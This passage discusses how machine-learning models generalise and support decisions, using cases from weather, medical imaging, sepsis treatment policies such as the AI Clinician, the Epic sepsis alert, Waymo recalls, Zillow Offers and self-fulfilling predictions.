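The best evidence for extrapolation comes from a different kind of model, a network that Tsao, Chaney and colleagues (2026) trained to continue rainstorms over southeast Texas from their first hours. In *Generated storm lifecycles fill the rare-event tail of short rainfall records*, they withheld the 96 most extreme stretches of rain, including Hurricane Harvey, from training and had the network generate 32 continuations of each. For a typical withheld storm, about a third of the continuations came within a factor of 1.25 of both the real duration and the real peak intensity.

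So a network can produce storms beyond its training data. But the researchers had told it to generate an extreme storm, whereas a forecaster has to find out whether one is coming. Their model is useful for testing flood defences against possible storms, but the result is little evidence of whether it could give early warnings.

### Shortcuts in medical images

AI weather models transferred knowledge between regions fairly well, probably because air and water obey the same laws everywhere and ERA5 describes every region in the same format. Hospitals differ much more. As in the earlier portable scanner example, a network can learn to recognise the hospital or its equipment instead of the disease, which researchers call *shortcut learning*.

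John Zech and colleagues documented the problem in 2018, in *Variable generalization performance of a deep learning model to detect pneumonia in chest radiographs*. They trained a network on chest X-rays from Mount Sinai Hospital in New York and the US National Institutes of Health. Its score is the probability that the network rates a random patient with pneumonia higher than a random patient without it, so guessing scores 0.5. The network scored 0.93 on held-back images from the same two places, but 0.82 on images from Indiana University's hospitals.

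About 34% of the Mount Sinai images showed pneumonia, compared with about 1% of the NIH images. A program that ignored the lungs and rated every Mount Sinai patient above every NIH patient would score about 0.86 on the mixed set. Networks can easily learn to tell the hospitals apart, and one that Zech and colleagues trained to do so was right for more than 99.9% of the images.

They then selected images to vary the shortcut directly. When pneumonia was equally common in the images from both training hospitals, the network did about as well in Indiana as on the held-back images. When they made pneumonia ten times as common at one hospital, the score rose on held-back images but not in Indiana, so a developer who looked only at held-back images would have chosen the worse training set.

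The same mistake recurred during the pandemic. In *AI for radiographic COVID-19 detection selects shortcuts over signal* (2021), DeGrave, Janizek and Lee examined networks that seemed to detect COVID-19 in chest X-rays almost perfectly. The images of infected and uninfected patients had come from different collections, and the networks relied partly on features such as the lettering that marks the left or right side of an X-ray. They did much worse on images from new hospitals. The robot planners that failed when the background changed colour had also relied on irrelevant features.

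Larger models trained on more varied data have not removed the problem. In 2025, *Current Pathology Foundation Models are unrobust to Medical Center Differences*, by de Jong, Marcus and Teuwen, tested ten large networks that turn microscope images of tissue into vectors for other programs to use. Preparation affects a sample's colours, and all ten networks strongly encoded which medical centre had prepared it. The biology of the tissue outweighed the centre in only one network, and only slightly. When programs that used these vectors mistook one cancer for another, the errors were caused specifically by images of other cancers from the same centre.

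The ten networks differed considerably, so some designs or training collections do help. But the comparison did not vary network size and training data separately, so it can't show which made the difference. The size of the effect may also differ between tissue samples and X-rays.

### From lower accuracy to worse decisions

Tests on new cases are good at finding where accuracy falls, but how much that matters depends on what people do with the prediction.

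Suppose a coastal city evacuates for any storm of Category 3 or above. If a Category 5 storm is forecast as Category 3, the city evacuates just as it would have with a correct forecast, so the regret is zero. If the city evacuates only for Category 4 or above, the same error leaves its people in the storm's path. A 200 km error in location can matter more than the error in category under either rule, because the wrong city may evacuate.

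None of the weather studies measured such decisions. Chalumeau and colleagues caution against treating their results as guidance for operational warnings, partly because they included no periods without cyclones. Evacuating a city for a storm that never arrives can also be harmful. Alet and colleagues note that forecasters mainly use averages of several models, so a model that underestimates wind speeds could still improve a warning if it puts the storm in the right place.

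For weather, researchers could calculate much of this afterwards, since they know where each storm went and could estimate the consequences of each possible decision. Medical records don't allow the same calculation because they contain only the results of the treatments patients received. A test at a new hospital can still show that a network misses more cases of pneumonia there.

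## Judging treatment recommendations from past records

To judge a new treatment policy from past records, researchers have to estimate what would have happened under treatments that the patients did not receive. This is difficult because many of the reasons doctors choose a treatment also affect whether the patient recovers. It would be fairly easy if doctors chose treatments at random.

### How a better drug can look worse

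Suppose a hospital has records of 1,000 patients with the same illness, half mild cases and half severe. Its doctors mostly gave drug A to the mild cases and drug B to the severe ones.

| | Drug A | Drug B |
|---|---|---|
| Mild | 400 patients, 10% died | 100 patients, 5% died |
| Severe | 100 patients, 50% died | 400 patients, 40% died |
| All | 500 patients, 18% died | 500 patients, 33% died |

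Drug B is better for both groups, but a model without data on severity estimates 18% deaths with A and 33% with B, so it recommends A. Giving everyone A would lead to 30% deaths, and giving everyone B to 22.5%. The regret is 7.5 percentage points, or 75 extra deaths per 1,000 patients. The recommendation is also worse than the doctors' existing choices, which led to 25.5% deaths.

This is confounding, because severity affects both the treatment and the outcome. Adding a million more such patients or testing on held-back records would not reveal the problem, because 18% of the patients who get A at this hospital do die. The prediction fails only when the hospital acts on it and starts giving A to severe cases.

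If the records include severity, the remedy is to compare the drugs within each severity group and then average over all patients. But a single field rarely captures severity. Clinicians also rely on what they see at the bedside and hear from patients, and Namkoong, Keramati and colleagues (2019) note in *Off-policy Policy Evaluation For Sequential Decisions Under Unobserved Confounding* that hospitals typically don't code such information in their records. A deep network that reads nurses' notes and scans could recover some of it, which is a good reason to use unstructured data here, but it can't recover what nobody recorded.

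### The AI Clinician

Sepsis is an infection that leads to life-threatening organ failure. Doctors treat it with intravenous fluids and with vasopressors, drugs that raise blood pressure, but they disagree about how much of each to give. In 2018, Komorowski, Celi and colleagues, in *The Artificial Intelligence Clinician learns optimal treatment strategies for sepsis*, presented a program that learns doses from records. It uses reinforcement learning, which searches for the policy that earns the most reward. They built it as follows:

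1. They took 17,083 patient stays in the intensive care units of one US teaching hospital and divided up to 72 hours of each stay into 4-hour blocks.
2. They described each block by 48 variables, such as age, blood pressure and laboratory results. A clustering program sorted the blocks into 750 groups of similar ones, and each group became a state.
3. They divided the doses of fluids and of vasopressors into five levels each, which gives 25 combinations.
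4. From 80% of the stays, they estimated how often each combination, given in each state, led to each other state, to survival or to death.
5. They set a reward of 100 for survival and −100 for death within 90 days, and calculated the policy with the highest expected reward.

The AI Clinician's world model is therefore a table of frequencies, not a deep network. The table has 750 × 25 = 18,750 pairs of state and treatment, but the training records contain only about ten blocks per pair on average, and far fewer for unusual treatments.

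The researchers built 500 versions with different groupings, chose the best by a cautious estimate on the remaining 20% of stays, and tested it on 79,073 stays at 128 other hospitals. The estimated value was 84.5 for the program's policy and 56.9 for the doctors' treatment. On average, the program recommended less fluid than the doctors gave, and it would have given vasopressors 30% of the time, compared with the doctors' 17%. Patients whose actual doses were close to the recommended ones died least often. Komorowski and colleagues claimed that the program's treatment was on average reliably better than that of human clinicians, but said it needed clinical trials.

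The claimed benefit is large enough to call for caution. If every survivor counts 100 and every death −100, a value of 56.9 corresponds to about 22% deaths and 84.5 to about 8%. The conversion is rough, since 16% of the patients in the test hospitals actually died there. Even so, the estimate implies that better doses of two existing treatments would prevent more than half of the deaths. According to the same article, all attempts over the previous 10 to 15 years to reduce sepsis deaths with new treatments had failed.

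### Reweighting old records

The estimate of 84.5 came from off-policy evaluation. The usual method, importance sampling, gives more weight to patients whose treatment happened to match the new policy. For a patient with states s₁ to sₙ and treatments a₁ to aₙ, the weight is

w = [p_new(a₁ | s₁) / p_old(a₁ | s₁)] × … × [p_new(aₙ | sₙ) / p_old(aₙ | sₙ)]

where p_new is the probability that the new policy would choose the treatment and p_old is the probability that the doctors would. The estimated value is the average of w × outcome over all patients.

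The drug example has only one decision. To evaluate "give everyone B", p_new is 1 for B and 0 for A, so patients who got A have a weight of zero. Doctors gave B to 20% of mild cases and 80% of severe ones, so the weights for patients who got B are 1 / 0.2 = 5 for mild cases and 1 / 0.8 = 1.25 for severe ones. Five mild patients and 160 severe patients died on B, so the estimate is 5 × 5 + 160 × 1.25 = 225 deaths per 1,000, which is the correct 22.5%. If the records omit severity, p_old is 0.5 for everyone and each patient who got B has a weight of 2. The estimate is then 330 deaths per 1,000, as misleading as the simple comparison, because the weights correct only for the reasons behind doctors' choices that are in the records.

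A second problem is that few records match the policy throughout a long treatment. Suppose doctors choose the recommended treatment half the time in every block. One record in 32 would match the policy over five blocks, but only about one in a million would match over 20, so even 79,073 patients would probably include no match. If one patient did match, that record would have a weight of about a million, and the whole estimate would depend on whether that patient survived.

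The AI Clinician's evaluation used a variant called weighted importance sampling, which divides by the sum of the weights instead of the number of patients. This keeps the estimate within the range of possible outcomes but can bias it. Suppose no severe patient had ever received drug A. The estimated death rate if everyone received A would then be based on the mild cases alone, and would be 10% instead of 30%.

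### Policies that undertreat the sickest patients

Gottesman, Johansson and colleagues (2018) described these problems in *Evaluating Reinforcement Learning Algorithms in Observational Health Settings*, a few months before the AI Clinician appeared. Three of the AI Clinician's developers co-wrote the paper. Its figures are for the team's own policies, learned from 19,275 sepsis patients with the same 4-hour blocks and 25 treatment combinations, so they don't apply directly to the AI Clinician.

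The learned policies tended to recommend minimal treatment for the sickest patients. Doctors nearly always treat such patients aggressively, and many die anyway, so the records contain many deaths after aggressive treatment and almost no cases of minimal treatment. The learning program therefore rated a treatment that doctors rarely or never tried as possibly better than one with known bad results. This error is called model exploitation, and it happens where the data give the least support.

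Off-policy evaluation could not reliably catch such errors. Of 3,855 test patients, only 25 on average had a weight above zero under the learned policy. Their stays were also unusually short, averaging 3.7 blocks compared with 13 for the whole group. Even a policy that always chose the doctors' most common treatment matched only 167 patients. One estimation method ranked a policy of never giving fluids or vasopressors above all others, because the only patients who matched it were healthy enough to need neither.

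A common alternative is to run the policy inside the learned model and count the predicted survivors. Gottesman and colleagues calculated that a value of about 50 on their scale meant that nobody died. The new policy scored about 70 in their model, which would require zero deaths and much shorter stays. The program had chosen this policy because it did well in that same model.

Gottesman and colleagues also tested whether recommendations can be judged by showing that deaths are rarest among patients who received about the recommended dose. They plotted deaths against the gap between the actual and recommended dose, then replaced the recommendations with random doses and with no treatment. The curves had much the same shape. Sicker patients get higher doses and die more often, and most recommended doses are small compared with the highest ones doctors give, so a large gap often just means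 that the patient was very ill. This considerably weakens the AI Clinician's second piece of evidence.

The recommendations also depended on arbitrary choices. When the researchers grouped patients from the same records into 100 states and repeated the grouping from different random starting points, the new policies agreed with the first on only 26% of treatments.

### The defence and a replication

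In a 2019 critique of the AI Clinician, Russell Jeter and colleagues objected, among other things, that a policy of giving no drugs usually scored higher than the doctors' treatment. In *Understanding the Artificial Intelligence Clinician and optimal treatment strategies for sepsis*, Komorowski, Celi and colleagues (2019) replied that their program was a proof of concept and far from ready to recommend doses to patients. They added that Jeter's team had used a different model and only 5,366 patients, all of whom had received both treatments, so the analysis left out the decision whether to start either one.

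They agreed that the no-drug policy scores well because the method counts only the healthiest patients when scoring it. They argued that the same bias can't explain the AI Clinician's score, because the AI Clinician recommends more vasopressors than doctors give. This rules out one form of the bias, but it doesn't show that the patients whose treatment matched the AI Clinician's advice were otherwise like the rest.

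The program could not choose treatments that were very rare in the data, and in 513 of the 750 states, doctors had chosen the recommended treatment more than 5% of the time. When the world model simulated the doctors' own policy, its results were also close to the records. It predicted a death rate of 22.47%, compared with 22.5% in reality, and an average of 14.51 blocks per patient, compared with 14.42.

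In *Trajectory Inspection*, Ji, Oberst and colleagues (2020) rebuilt the AI Clinician from its published code and compared its rollouts with patients' medical notes. Their findings undermine both points, although some of their copy's recommendations may differ from the original's.

The limit on rare treatments excluded only those that doctors had chosen fewer than five times in a state. One state, with mostly normal measurements, occurred 632 times in the training data. Doctors most often gave a small amount of fluid and no vasopressor. Of the patients who received this treatment, 148 survived and 13 died, a survival rate of 92%. The program instead recommended 848 ml of fluid and a vasopressor, which doctors had given six times. All six patients survived, so the model rated this treatment higher. But even if its true survival rate were also 92%, all six patients would survive about 60% of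 the time.

The program made similar recommendations in other states. In the 100 states where the recommended treatment was rarest, doctors had chosen it about six times on average, compared with about 155 times for their most common choice. In 99 of these states, the doctors' most common choice was no vasopressor, but in 87, the program recommended one. Gottesman and colleagues' policies recommended too little treatment for the sickest patients, while this program recommended powerful drugs for patients who seemed not to need them. Both errors favour treatments with few recorded results, as the optimizer's curse predicts.

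The world model also had a flaw that wasn't visible in the matching averages. The records stop after 20 blocks even if the patient is still in intensive care, and the program treats the patient's eventual survival or death as the next event. The model can't tell that the outcome is moved forward like this only at block 20, so patients in its rollouts leave too early. Of the rollouts that ended in discharge and survival, 53% ended with the patient still on vasopressors, compared with 5% of recorded stays with the same outcome. Doctors normally wean patients off these drugs and watch them before discharge.

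Another patient died after doctors found advanced lung cancer. All five rollouts for this patient predicted survival, and two ended within four hours. The model had little information about underlying illnesses of this kind, so it predicted that careful dosing of fluids and vasopressors would save the patient, although neither treatment could cure the cancer.

Nagendran, Festor and colleagues (2023) reported in *Quantifying the impact of AI recommendations with explanations on prescription decision making* that a prospective evaluation of the AI Clinician was under way. In their own experiment, the system's advice changed the doses doctors prescribed for cases on a screen.

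### Deep successors

Sorting patients into 750 groups discards much of their history, so several later systems use deep networks instead. In *Optimizing Medical Treatment for Sepsis in Intensive Care*, Li, Albert-Smet and Faisal (2020) trained a network to summarise all of a patient's earlier measurements and treatments in a latent state and predict the next measurements from it. Their system searches through predicted futures and can recommend any dose, rather than one of 25 combinations.

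The evaluation compared the two systems' advice with the judgement of three intensive care consultants on ten patient records. For the AI Clinician, 23% of the vasopressor doses were outside the range that any of the three found acceptable, compared with 3% for the new system and 3% for the doses in the records. These percentages are rough because there were so few doctors and patients. Agreement with consultants is evidence that a dose is reasonable, but not that it is better than usual care.

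Nanayakkara, Clermont and colleagues (2022) built known physiology into the network in *Unifying cardiovascular modelling with deep reinforcement learning for uncertainty aware control*. Equations for the heart and blood vessels turn the network's latent state into predicted heart rate and blood pressure, so the latent state has to represent quantities such as vessel resistance. They also reduced the choice to nine treatment combinations so the data would contain enough examples of each.

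Nanayakkara and colleagues' system consistently recommended vasopressors for patients close to death. Doctors had given them only about 40% of the time, and less often in the last ten hours. The researchers warn against concluding that the doctors were wrong. Families and doctors often decide to stop treatment when a patient is dying, and the data did not include those decisions. The system therefore could not distinguish deaths caused by a lack of vasopressors from deaths where doctors had withheld them because the patient was already dying. A better model of physiology would not solve this, because the data would still lack the decisions to stop treatment.

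Evaluation methods have not always improved along with the models. *Learning Optimal Treatment Strategies for Sepsis Using Offline Reinforcement Learning* (2022) still supports its policy by reporting that death rates were mostly lower when doctors gave doses close to the recommended ones. Gottesman and colleagues had already found the same pattern when the recommended doses were random.

A more basic question is whether these networks learn what the treatments do. Park, Sivaraman and Perer (2024), in *How Consistent Are Clinicians?*, trained transformers on hourly records of 33,779 patients to predict how the severity of their illness would change over the next 6, 12 or 18 hours. Networks that received the doses doctors gave in those hours were about as accurate as networks that did not. For the networks that received doses, shuffling the doses between patients or setting them all to zero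 made little difference.

Networks trained to predict the doses performed poorly, which means that doctors gave similar patients different doses. Consistent treatment therefore doesn't explain why the doses added so little to the predictions. Park and colleagues think it more likely that the variation was too small to change the outcome measurably, or that their networks failed to use it. In either case, a world model can predict patients' progress quite well and still be useless for choosing a dose, because it predicts nearly the same future for every dose.

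### Bounds for what the records leave out

Nobody can prove from the records alone that they include every common cause of treatment and outcome. Researchers can instead assume a limit on how strongly hidden causes affect doctors' choices, and calculate the range of results consistent with that limit. Namkoong and colleagues express the limit as a number, Γ (gamma). Hidden causes have no influence on the choices if Γ is 1, while a Γ of 2 means that, for two patients with identical records, they can change the odds of getting one treatment over another by a factor of at most two.

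In the drug example, the odds of getting B are 4 to 1 for severe cases and 1 to 4 for mild ones, so Γ is 16 if the records omit severity. If an analyst assumes that Γ is at most 2, the calculation gives at most 24% deaths when everyone gets A and at least 26% when everyone gets B. A then seems clearly better, but the true figures are 30% for A and 22.5% for B. The two ranges overlap only if the analyst allows a Γ above about 2.25, and then the records can't settle which drug is better. The calculation is only as reliable as the assumed limit, which Namkoong and colleagues suggest setting with the help of the doctors who make the decisions.

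Repeated decisions make the problem much worse. Namkoong and colleagues give an example in which the drug has no effect. Half the patients have a hidden trait that guarantees recovery, and nobody else recovers. With Γ at 2, patients with the trait might have a 59% chance of getting the drug in each block, and the others a 41% chance. Among patients who got the drug every time, the share who recover is 59% after one block, 85% after five and 99.9% after 20. Off-policy evaluation would estimate an almost perfect recovery rate for a useless drug, when the true rate is 50%, and more records would not correct the error.

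Useful bounds are possible if hidden factors affect only one decision. Namkoong and colleagues tested this with simulated sepsis patients, whose unrecorded illnesses influenced only one of the doctors' decisions, whether to give antibiotics on arrival. A simple bound confirmed that antibiotics were the better choice only up to a Γ of 1.75. Their method, which uses the same data more efficiently, did so up to 5.6. Assuming that hidden factors affect only one decision is plausible when it is the first decision and doctors don't yet know much about the patient, but hard to defend for drug doses that they adjust every few hours at the bedside.

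### When to start vasopressin

*Optimal Vasopressin Initiation in Septic Shock* (Kalimouttou, Kennedy and colleagues, 2025) is a more recent large study, on a narrower question than the AI Clinician's. Patients in septic shock, the form of sepsis with dangerously low blood pressure, usually get the vasopressor norepinephrine first, and doctors may add a second one, vasopressin. The study used reinforcement learning to find a rule for when to add vasopressin, with data on 14,453 patients from 232 hospitals. The model learned from 3,608 of them at five Californian hospitals, according to a summary by the European intensive care society (ESICM, *Optimal Vasopressin Initiation in Septic Shock*, 2025). The researchers checked it on the others.

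Choosing when to start one drug is much easier to evaluate than choosing among 25 combinations in every block, because far more patients' records match any given rule. Using data from many hospitals also makes the result less likely to depend on the habits of one. But the rule still differs greatly from practice. According to Lesnick's summary for clinicians, it recommended vasopressin for 87% of patients, whereas doctors gave it to 31%. At least 56% of patients therefore never received a drug that the rule would have given them. The rule also started vasopressin earlier, at a median of four hours into shock instead of five, and when patients were on a lower dose of norepinephrine.

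After adjustment for differences between patients, those whose treatment agreed with the rule had 0.81 times the odds of dying in hospital that other patients had (95% confidence interval 0.73 to 0.91). If 30% of patients would otherwise die, about 26% would die at these lower odds. This benefit is far more believable than the one estimated for the AI Clinician. The CHEST Physician headline *Study shows earlier vasopressin initiation for sepsis reduced in-hospital mortality* still overstates the evidence, since the study compared past patients and did not assign anyone to earlier treatment. In the article, the critical care doctor Natalie Achamallah says that the study does not show that reinforcement learning makes these decisions better than clinicians.

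The confidence interval accounts for chance but not for hidden confounding, which could bias the result in either direction. If doctors added vasopressin mainly for patients who looked worse than their records suggest, the drug would seem less useful than it is. If they withheld it from patients whose treatment they had decided to stop, it would seem more useful than it is.

Earlier randomised trials of vasopressin in sepsis found no significant reduction in deaths, according to *OVISS*, The Bottom Line's review of the study. Those trials give a reason to doubt a large benefit from the drug itself, but they don't refute the new rule, because none of them assigned patients to follow it.

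## Systems in use: what monitoring has found

Once a system is in use, people act on its predictions, so the records its operators use to monitor it also contain the effects of its advice. This affects the evidence on a hospital alert, a fleet of driverless taxis and a house-buying business. In each case, people still disagree about part of what went wrong.

### The Epic sepsis alert

Epic Systems sells the records software that more than half of US hospitals use. In 2018 it released a program that gives every patient a sepsis score every 15 minutes. When a score reaches a threshold, the program alerts the staff, which amounts to a recommendation to check that patient for sepsis. Unlike the AI Clinician, it doesn't recommend doses.

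The original version is a logistic regression, which multiplies each input, such as a laboratory value, by a fixed weight, adds up the results and converts the sum into a probability. Because it isn't a deep network, its record is evidence about the risks of putting a prediction program into use, not about deep learning.

In 2021, researchers at the University of Michigan published an outside test of Epic's sepsis prediction tool, using records of 38,455 stays by 27,697 patients at their own hospital in 2018 and 2019. As in the pneumonia study, the main measure was the AUC, which scores how well a program ranks patients with the illness above those without it; guessing gives 0.5. Epic had reported an AUC of 0.76 to 0.83, according to the University of Michigan's *Popular sepsis prediction tool less accurate than claimed*, but the researchers found 0.63.

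The program missed about two-thirds of the stays with sepsis (1,709 of 2,552). It raised alerts in 18% of all stays, but only 12% of the flagged patients had sepsis, so staff would have to check eight flagged patients to find one case. The most important figure for a decision is the 183 patients, or 7% of those with sepsis, who had an alert and had not received timely antibiotics. Doctors were already treating the other correctly flagged patients in time.

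Epic disputed the study, as Jercich reported in *Research suggests Epic Sepsis Model is lacking in predictive power*. Much of the disagreement is about what counts as sepsis and when it starts. Epic had identified cases from billing codes and dated their onset from when a clinician intervened, for instance by ordering antibiotics. Karandeep Singh, one of the Michigan researchers, said Epic's analysis wasn't wrong, but that it tested whether the program could predict the sepsis clinicians recognised, when they recognised it. This is a poor test of an alert meant to find cases that clinicians miss.

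The original version did worse at hospitals where more patients had sepsis, cancer or several illnesses at once, according to the University of Michigan's *Epic sepsis model’s ability to predict depends on hospital factors*.

Epic released a second version of its sepsis model in 2022. It adds up the results of many small decision trees, and each hospital can adjust it to its own past patients. In *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model*, Wong, Currey and colleagues (2026) tested both versions on 227,091 hospital visits at four US health systems. The new version did better at every site, with an AUC of 0.82 to 0.92, compared with 0.65 to 0.84 for the old one. With the threshold set to catch 60% of cases, 13% to 26% of the flagged patients had sepsis, about twice the share with the old version.

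The threshold needed to catch 60% of the sepsis cases studied ranged from 14 to 37 on a scale of 100, so a hospital can't just copy another's setting. Epic advises against relying on scores from the first hour if the patient has no blood count yet. The study therefore left out patients who developed sepsis in that time. They made up 10% to 30% of all sepsis cases. At Michigan, where the share was highest, catching 60% of the remaining cases means catching about 42% of all sepsis cases.

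Staff must respond to individual alerts, and an AUC for whole stays is a poor measure of how accurate those alerts are. In *Patient Versus Prediction-Level Evaluation of a Dynamic Clinical Prediction Model of Sepsis*, the new version had an AUC of 0.86 when each stay counted once, but 0.62 when each score counted separately. There were about 24 false alerts for every true one.

The alerts may also affect which patients are counted as having sepsis. Wong and colleagues count a patient only if doctors ordered a culture and gave antibiotics, and an alert can prompt doctors to do both. They think the effect is small, because the sepsis rate didn't change after the switch and the old version had already been sending alerts. The unchanged rate suggests that the switch had little effect on diagnosis, but it can't establish how much the alerts from either version influence it. The comparison may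 also favour the new version, since staff saw its alerts while the old version ran silently. The study was not designed to measure whether fewer patients died.

### Recalls of driverless taxis

A driverless taxi has to predict what other road users will do and choose its own manoeuvres accordingly, and developers use deep networks for much of this. Waymo, which runs driverless taxis in several US cities, describes safety defects in recall reports to the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA). It doesn't specify in these reports which parts of the software are deep networks, but it distinguishes fairly well between wrong predictions and wrong choices.

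In the autumn of 2025, Waymo's taxis sometimes stopped or slowed for a school bus with flashing red lights and then drove on too early. According to Waymo's account in NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025), the software has a feature that moves the car out of the way when it is blocking a bus or another priority vehicle. The feature had not caused this problem until a software version released on 20 August changed how the car predicts what other road users intend to do. With the new predictions, the software sometimes treated the car as blocking the school bus and drove it past.

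The new predictions exposed a weakness in the planner, which could rank getting out of the way above waiting for the bus. Waymo's remedy changed that ranking. Waymo doesn't say whether the new method predicted other road users better on average, but it may well have. If so, the release could have passed a test of prediction accuracy alone, because the fault depended on how the planner used the predictions.

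Waymo's monitoring found the first known case of a taxi improperly passing a school bus on 22 September. In October, engineers investigating a rise in such cases traced the cause, and Waymo updated the software on all 3,067 vehicles between 5 and 17 November. Waymo links 12 traffic citations and no collisions to the fault. According to Transport Topics' *3,000 Waymo Taxis Recalled After School Bus Passing Problems*, the school district in Austin, Texas, counted 19 incidents, five of them after Waymo's letter of 5 November reassuring it about software updates. The district had reason to doubt the fix, although some of the cars in those five incidents may not have received it yet.

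Two recalls in 2026 concerned other hazards. In one, a taxi on a faster road might detect a flooded lane but respond incorrectly, slowing down without stopping, according to NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E026* (2026).

The other recall covered 3,871 vehicles that could enter motorway construction zones at speed. In April, six taxis in Phoenix drove past signs closing a ramp. Waymo restricted motorway driving until it had improved the cars' response to closures. On 18 May, seven taxis in the San Francisco Bay Area drove between cones into lanes where construction was under way. NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E035* (2026) attributes the defect to the cars giving too much priority to avoiding other hazards "and/or" failing to recognise the zone. The remedy addresses both faults, so its success would not show which one was responsible.

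Waymo's overall safety record is much better than these incidents suggest. The company reports 80% fewer injury crashes than human drivers and 91% fewer serious-injury crashes (BGR, *Waymo Issued A Huge Safety Recall On Its Self-Driving Cars*). Its chief safety officer claims that its rate of injury crashes involving pedestrians is 12 times lower than that of human drivers (Axios, *Waymo agrees to software recall to fix illegal school bus passing*, 2025). These are the company's own figures, and they depend on which human driving it uses for comparison.

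The crash figures could be right despite the recalls, because a fleet can crash less often than human drivers and still handle school buses badly. But the figures can't show that the cars are safe around school buses, because they don't count illegal passes that put children at risk without causing a collision. Human drivers are also the wrong comparison for deciding whether to release an update, since an update can be safer than a human driver but more dangerous than the software it replaces.

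### Zillow's house purchases

Zillow, a US property website, ran Zillow Offers, a business that bought, renovated and resold houses. It decided how much to offer for a house partly by forecasting the resale price. Zillow (2021) announced in November that it would close Zillow Offers and cut about a quarter of the company's staff. Its chief executive, Rich Barton, said that house prices had proved far less predictable than the company had expected.

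Zillow's forecasts of house prices were wrong, and in the third quarter it bought houses for more than it later expected to sell them for. It wrote down their value by about $304 million and expected to lose another $240 million to $265 million in the fourth quarter, mostly on houses it had yet to buy.

The write-down, though, compares the purchase prices with a newer forecast rather than with actual sales, so it does not measure the original error. The newer forecast was also wrong. The Real Deal (2022) reported that Zillow later sold houses faster and at much smaller losses than it had expected, with an average loss of about $25,000 per house before interest.

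Zillow's accounts also show problems that better forecasts would not have solved. The part of the company that contained Zillow Offers lost $539 million before tax in the first nine months of 2021, and would have lost about $235 million even without the write-down. It had also lost $254 million in the same months of 2020, on roughly half the sales, well before the forecasts of 2021 failed. According to ZDNet's *Zillow says difficulty of forecasting, huge capital need felled home buying business*, Zillow said that the business could become consistently profitable only at a large scale, which would need too much capital and make earnings too volatile.

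The company had also bought houses faster than it could sell them. In the third quarter it bought 9,680 and sold 3,032 (Michigan Public, 2021). Zillow attributed its lower-than-expected revenue mainly to a shortage of capacity for renovation and resale. A house that waits longer for renovation needs a price forecast further into the future, so buying this quickly made forecasting harder.

Sellers' choices may have added to the losses. *Zillow Offers' "Volatile Error Rate"*, a teaching case from the US business school Darden, names adverse selection as one possible cause. Suppose a company's offers are correct on average, but $20,000 too high for half of the houses and $20,000 too low for the other half. Sellers who know what their houses are worth accept only the high offers, so the company overpays by $20,000 on every house it buys. This resembles the optimizer's curse, except that the sellers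 do the selecting. Testing the forecasts on all houses sold in a city would not reveal the problem.

Bank of America examined more than 300 houses that Zillow had bought and listed for sale, and concluded that the company had vastly overpaid in some cities (Kahn, *Zillow’s house-flipping unit was vastly overpaying in some cities*, 2021). The sample left out houses that had already sold, which may have been the better purchases. Adverse selection, a poor forecast or a deliberate decision to bid high could each explain the overpaying, and the published figures aren't enough to tell them apart.

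### Predictions that come true because people act on them

Zillow's losses made its forecasting failure hard to overlook, but a prediction can also cause harm that makes it look more accurate. *When accurate prediction models yield harmful self-fulfilling prophecies* (van Amsterdam, van Geloven and colleagues, 2025) describes a hypothetical hospital that gives radiotherapy to patients with late-stage cancer. Because the treatment has side effects, the hospital wants to limit it to patients who benefit enough. It trains a model on past records to predict who will survive six months, and stops treating those whose predicted survival is poor.

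Suppose half of 1,000 patients have slow-growing tumours and half have fast-growing ones. Until now, everyone has received radiotherapy. It doesn't change survival for patients with slow tumours, but it raises six-month survival from 20% to 40% for those with fast ones. The records contain no untreated patients, so the model can't learn the effect of treatment from them. It predicts the survival rates in the records, and the hospital treats only patients whose predicted survival is above 50%.

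| | Predicted survival | Survival when all get radiotherapy | Survival under the new rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| Slow-growing tumours | 60% | 60% | 60% |
| Fast-growing tumours | 40% | 40% | 20% |

The hospital now treats exactly the wrong patients, and 100 more people die within six months. Yet the model's AUC rises from 0.60 to 0.71, because the group predicted to do worse now does even worse. Someone monitoring only the AUC would conclude that the model had improved.

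A higher AUC can also be a sign of benefit. Van Amsterdam and colleagues prove which changes in AUC indicate harm, but their proof covers a simplified setting with two groups of patients, one treatment, and an earlier policy of treating everyone or no one.

| Who gets treatment under the new rule | Who got it before | If the AUC rises | If the AUC falls |
|---|---|---|---|
| Patients with a high predicted risk | No one | Harm | Benefit |
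| Patients with a high predicted risk | Everyone | Benefit | Harm |
| Patients with a good predicted outcome | No one | Benefit | Harm |
| Patients with a good predicted outcome | Everyone | Harm | Benefit |

If a hospital starts giving an effective drug to patients whom a model rates at high risk of a heart attack, fewer of them will have one. The model's scores then become worse at separating patients who have heart attacks from those who don't, so its AUC falls. A hospital that monitors only the AUC might withdraw a model that saves lives.

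Checking *calibration* detects the problem in the radiotherapy example. A model is calibrated if, among patients with a predicted survival of 40%, about 40% survive, but in that example only 20% do. The heart attack model would also fail this check, because it had helped patients. Van Amsterdam and colleagues prove that in their setting, a model that is calibrated both before and after the hospital starts to use it has made no difference to patients' outcomes. Either nobody's treatment changed, or it changed only for patients on whom the treatment has no effect.

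A natural response to poor calibration is to retrain the model on newer records. In the radiotherapy example, the retrained model would predict 20% survival for fast-growing tumours. It would pass the calibration check, because 20% is correct for untreated patients. The hospital would continue to withhold treatment, so the next year's records would look the same and further retraining would change nothing.

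In *Performative Prediction*, Perdomo, Zrnic and colleagues (2020) call such a state *performatively stable*, meaning that the model's predictions fit the outcomes that result from acting on them. Predictions are *performative* when they influence what they are meant to predict. The paper works out when repeated retraining reaches a stable state with nearly the lowest possible prediction error. In the radiotherapy example, retraining reaches a stable state after one round, and that state includes the 100 additional deaths.

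Choosing the model with the lowest error after deployment wouldn't solve this. The average squared error of a perfectly calibrated model would be 0.24 if everyone received radiotherapy but only 0.20 under the harmful rule, because a death rate of 80% is easier to predict than one of 60%. *Performative Prediction* (Hardt and Mendler-Dünner, 2023) distinguishes learning from steering. A model can reduce its error by learning more about patients, or its use can steer their outcomes towards ones that are easier to predict. *Revisiting the Predictability of Performative, Social Events* (2025) shows that a predictor can shape outcomes and still make predictions that no practical test can distinguish from the actual outcomes.

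The radiotherapy hospital is invented, and these proofs don't show how common such cases are. In simulations, Van Amsterdam and colleagues found harmful self-fulfilling predictions even with moderate treatment effects. Doctors also use this kind of rule in practice, relying on prognostic scores in small cell lung cancer partly to avoid treating patients they expect to do badly anyway.

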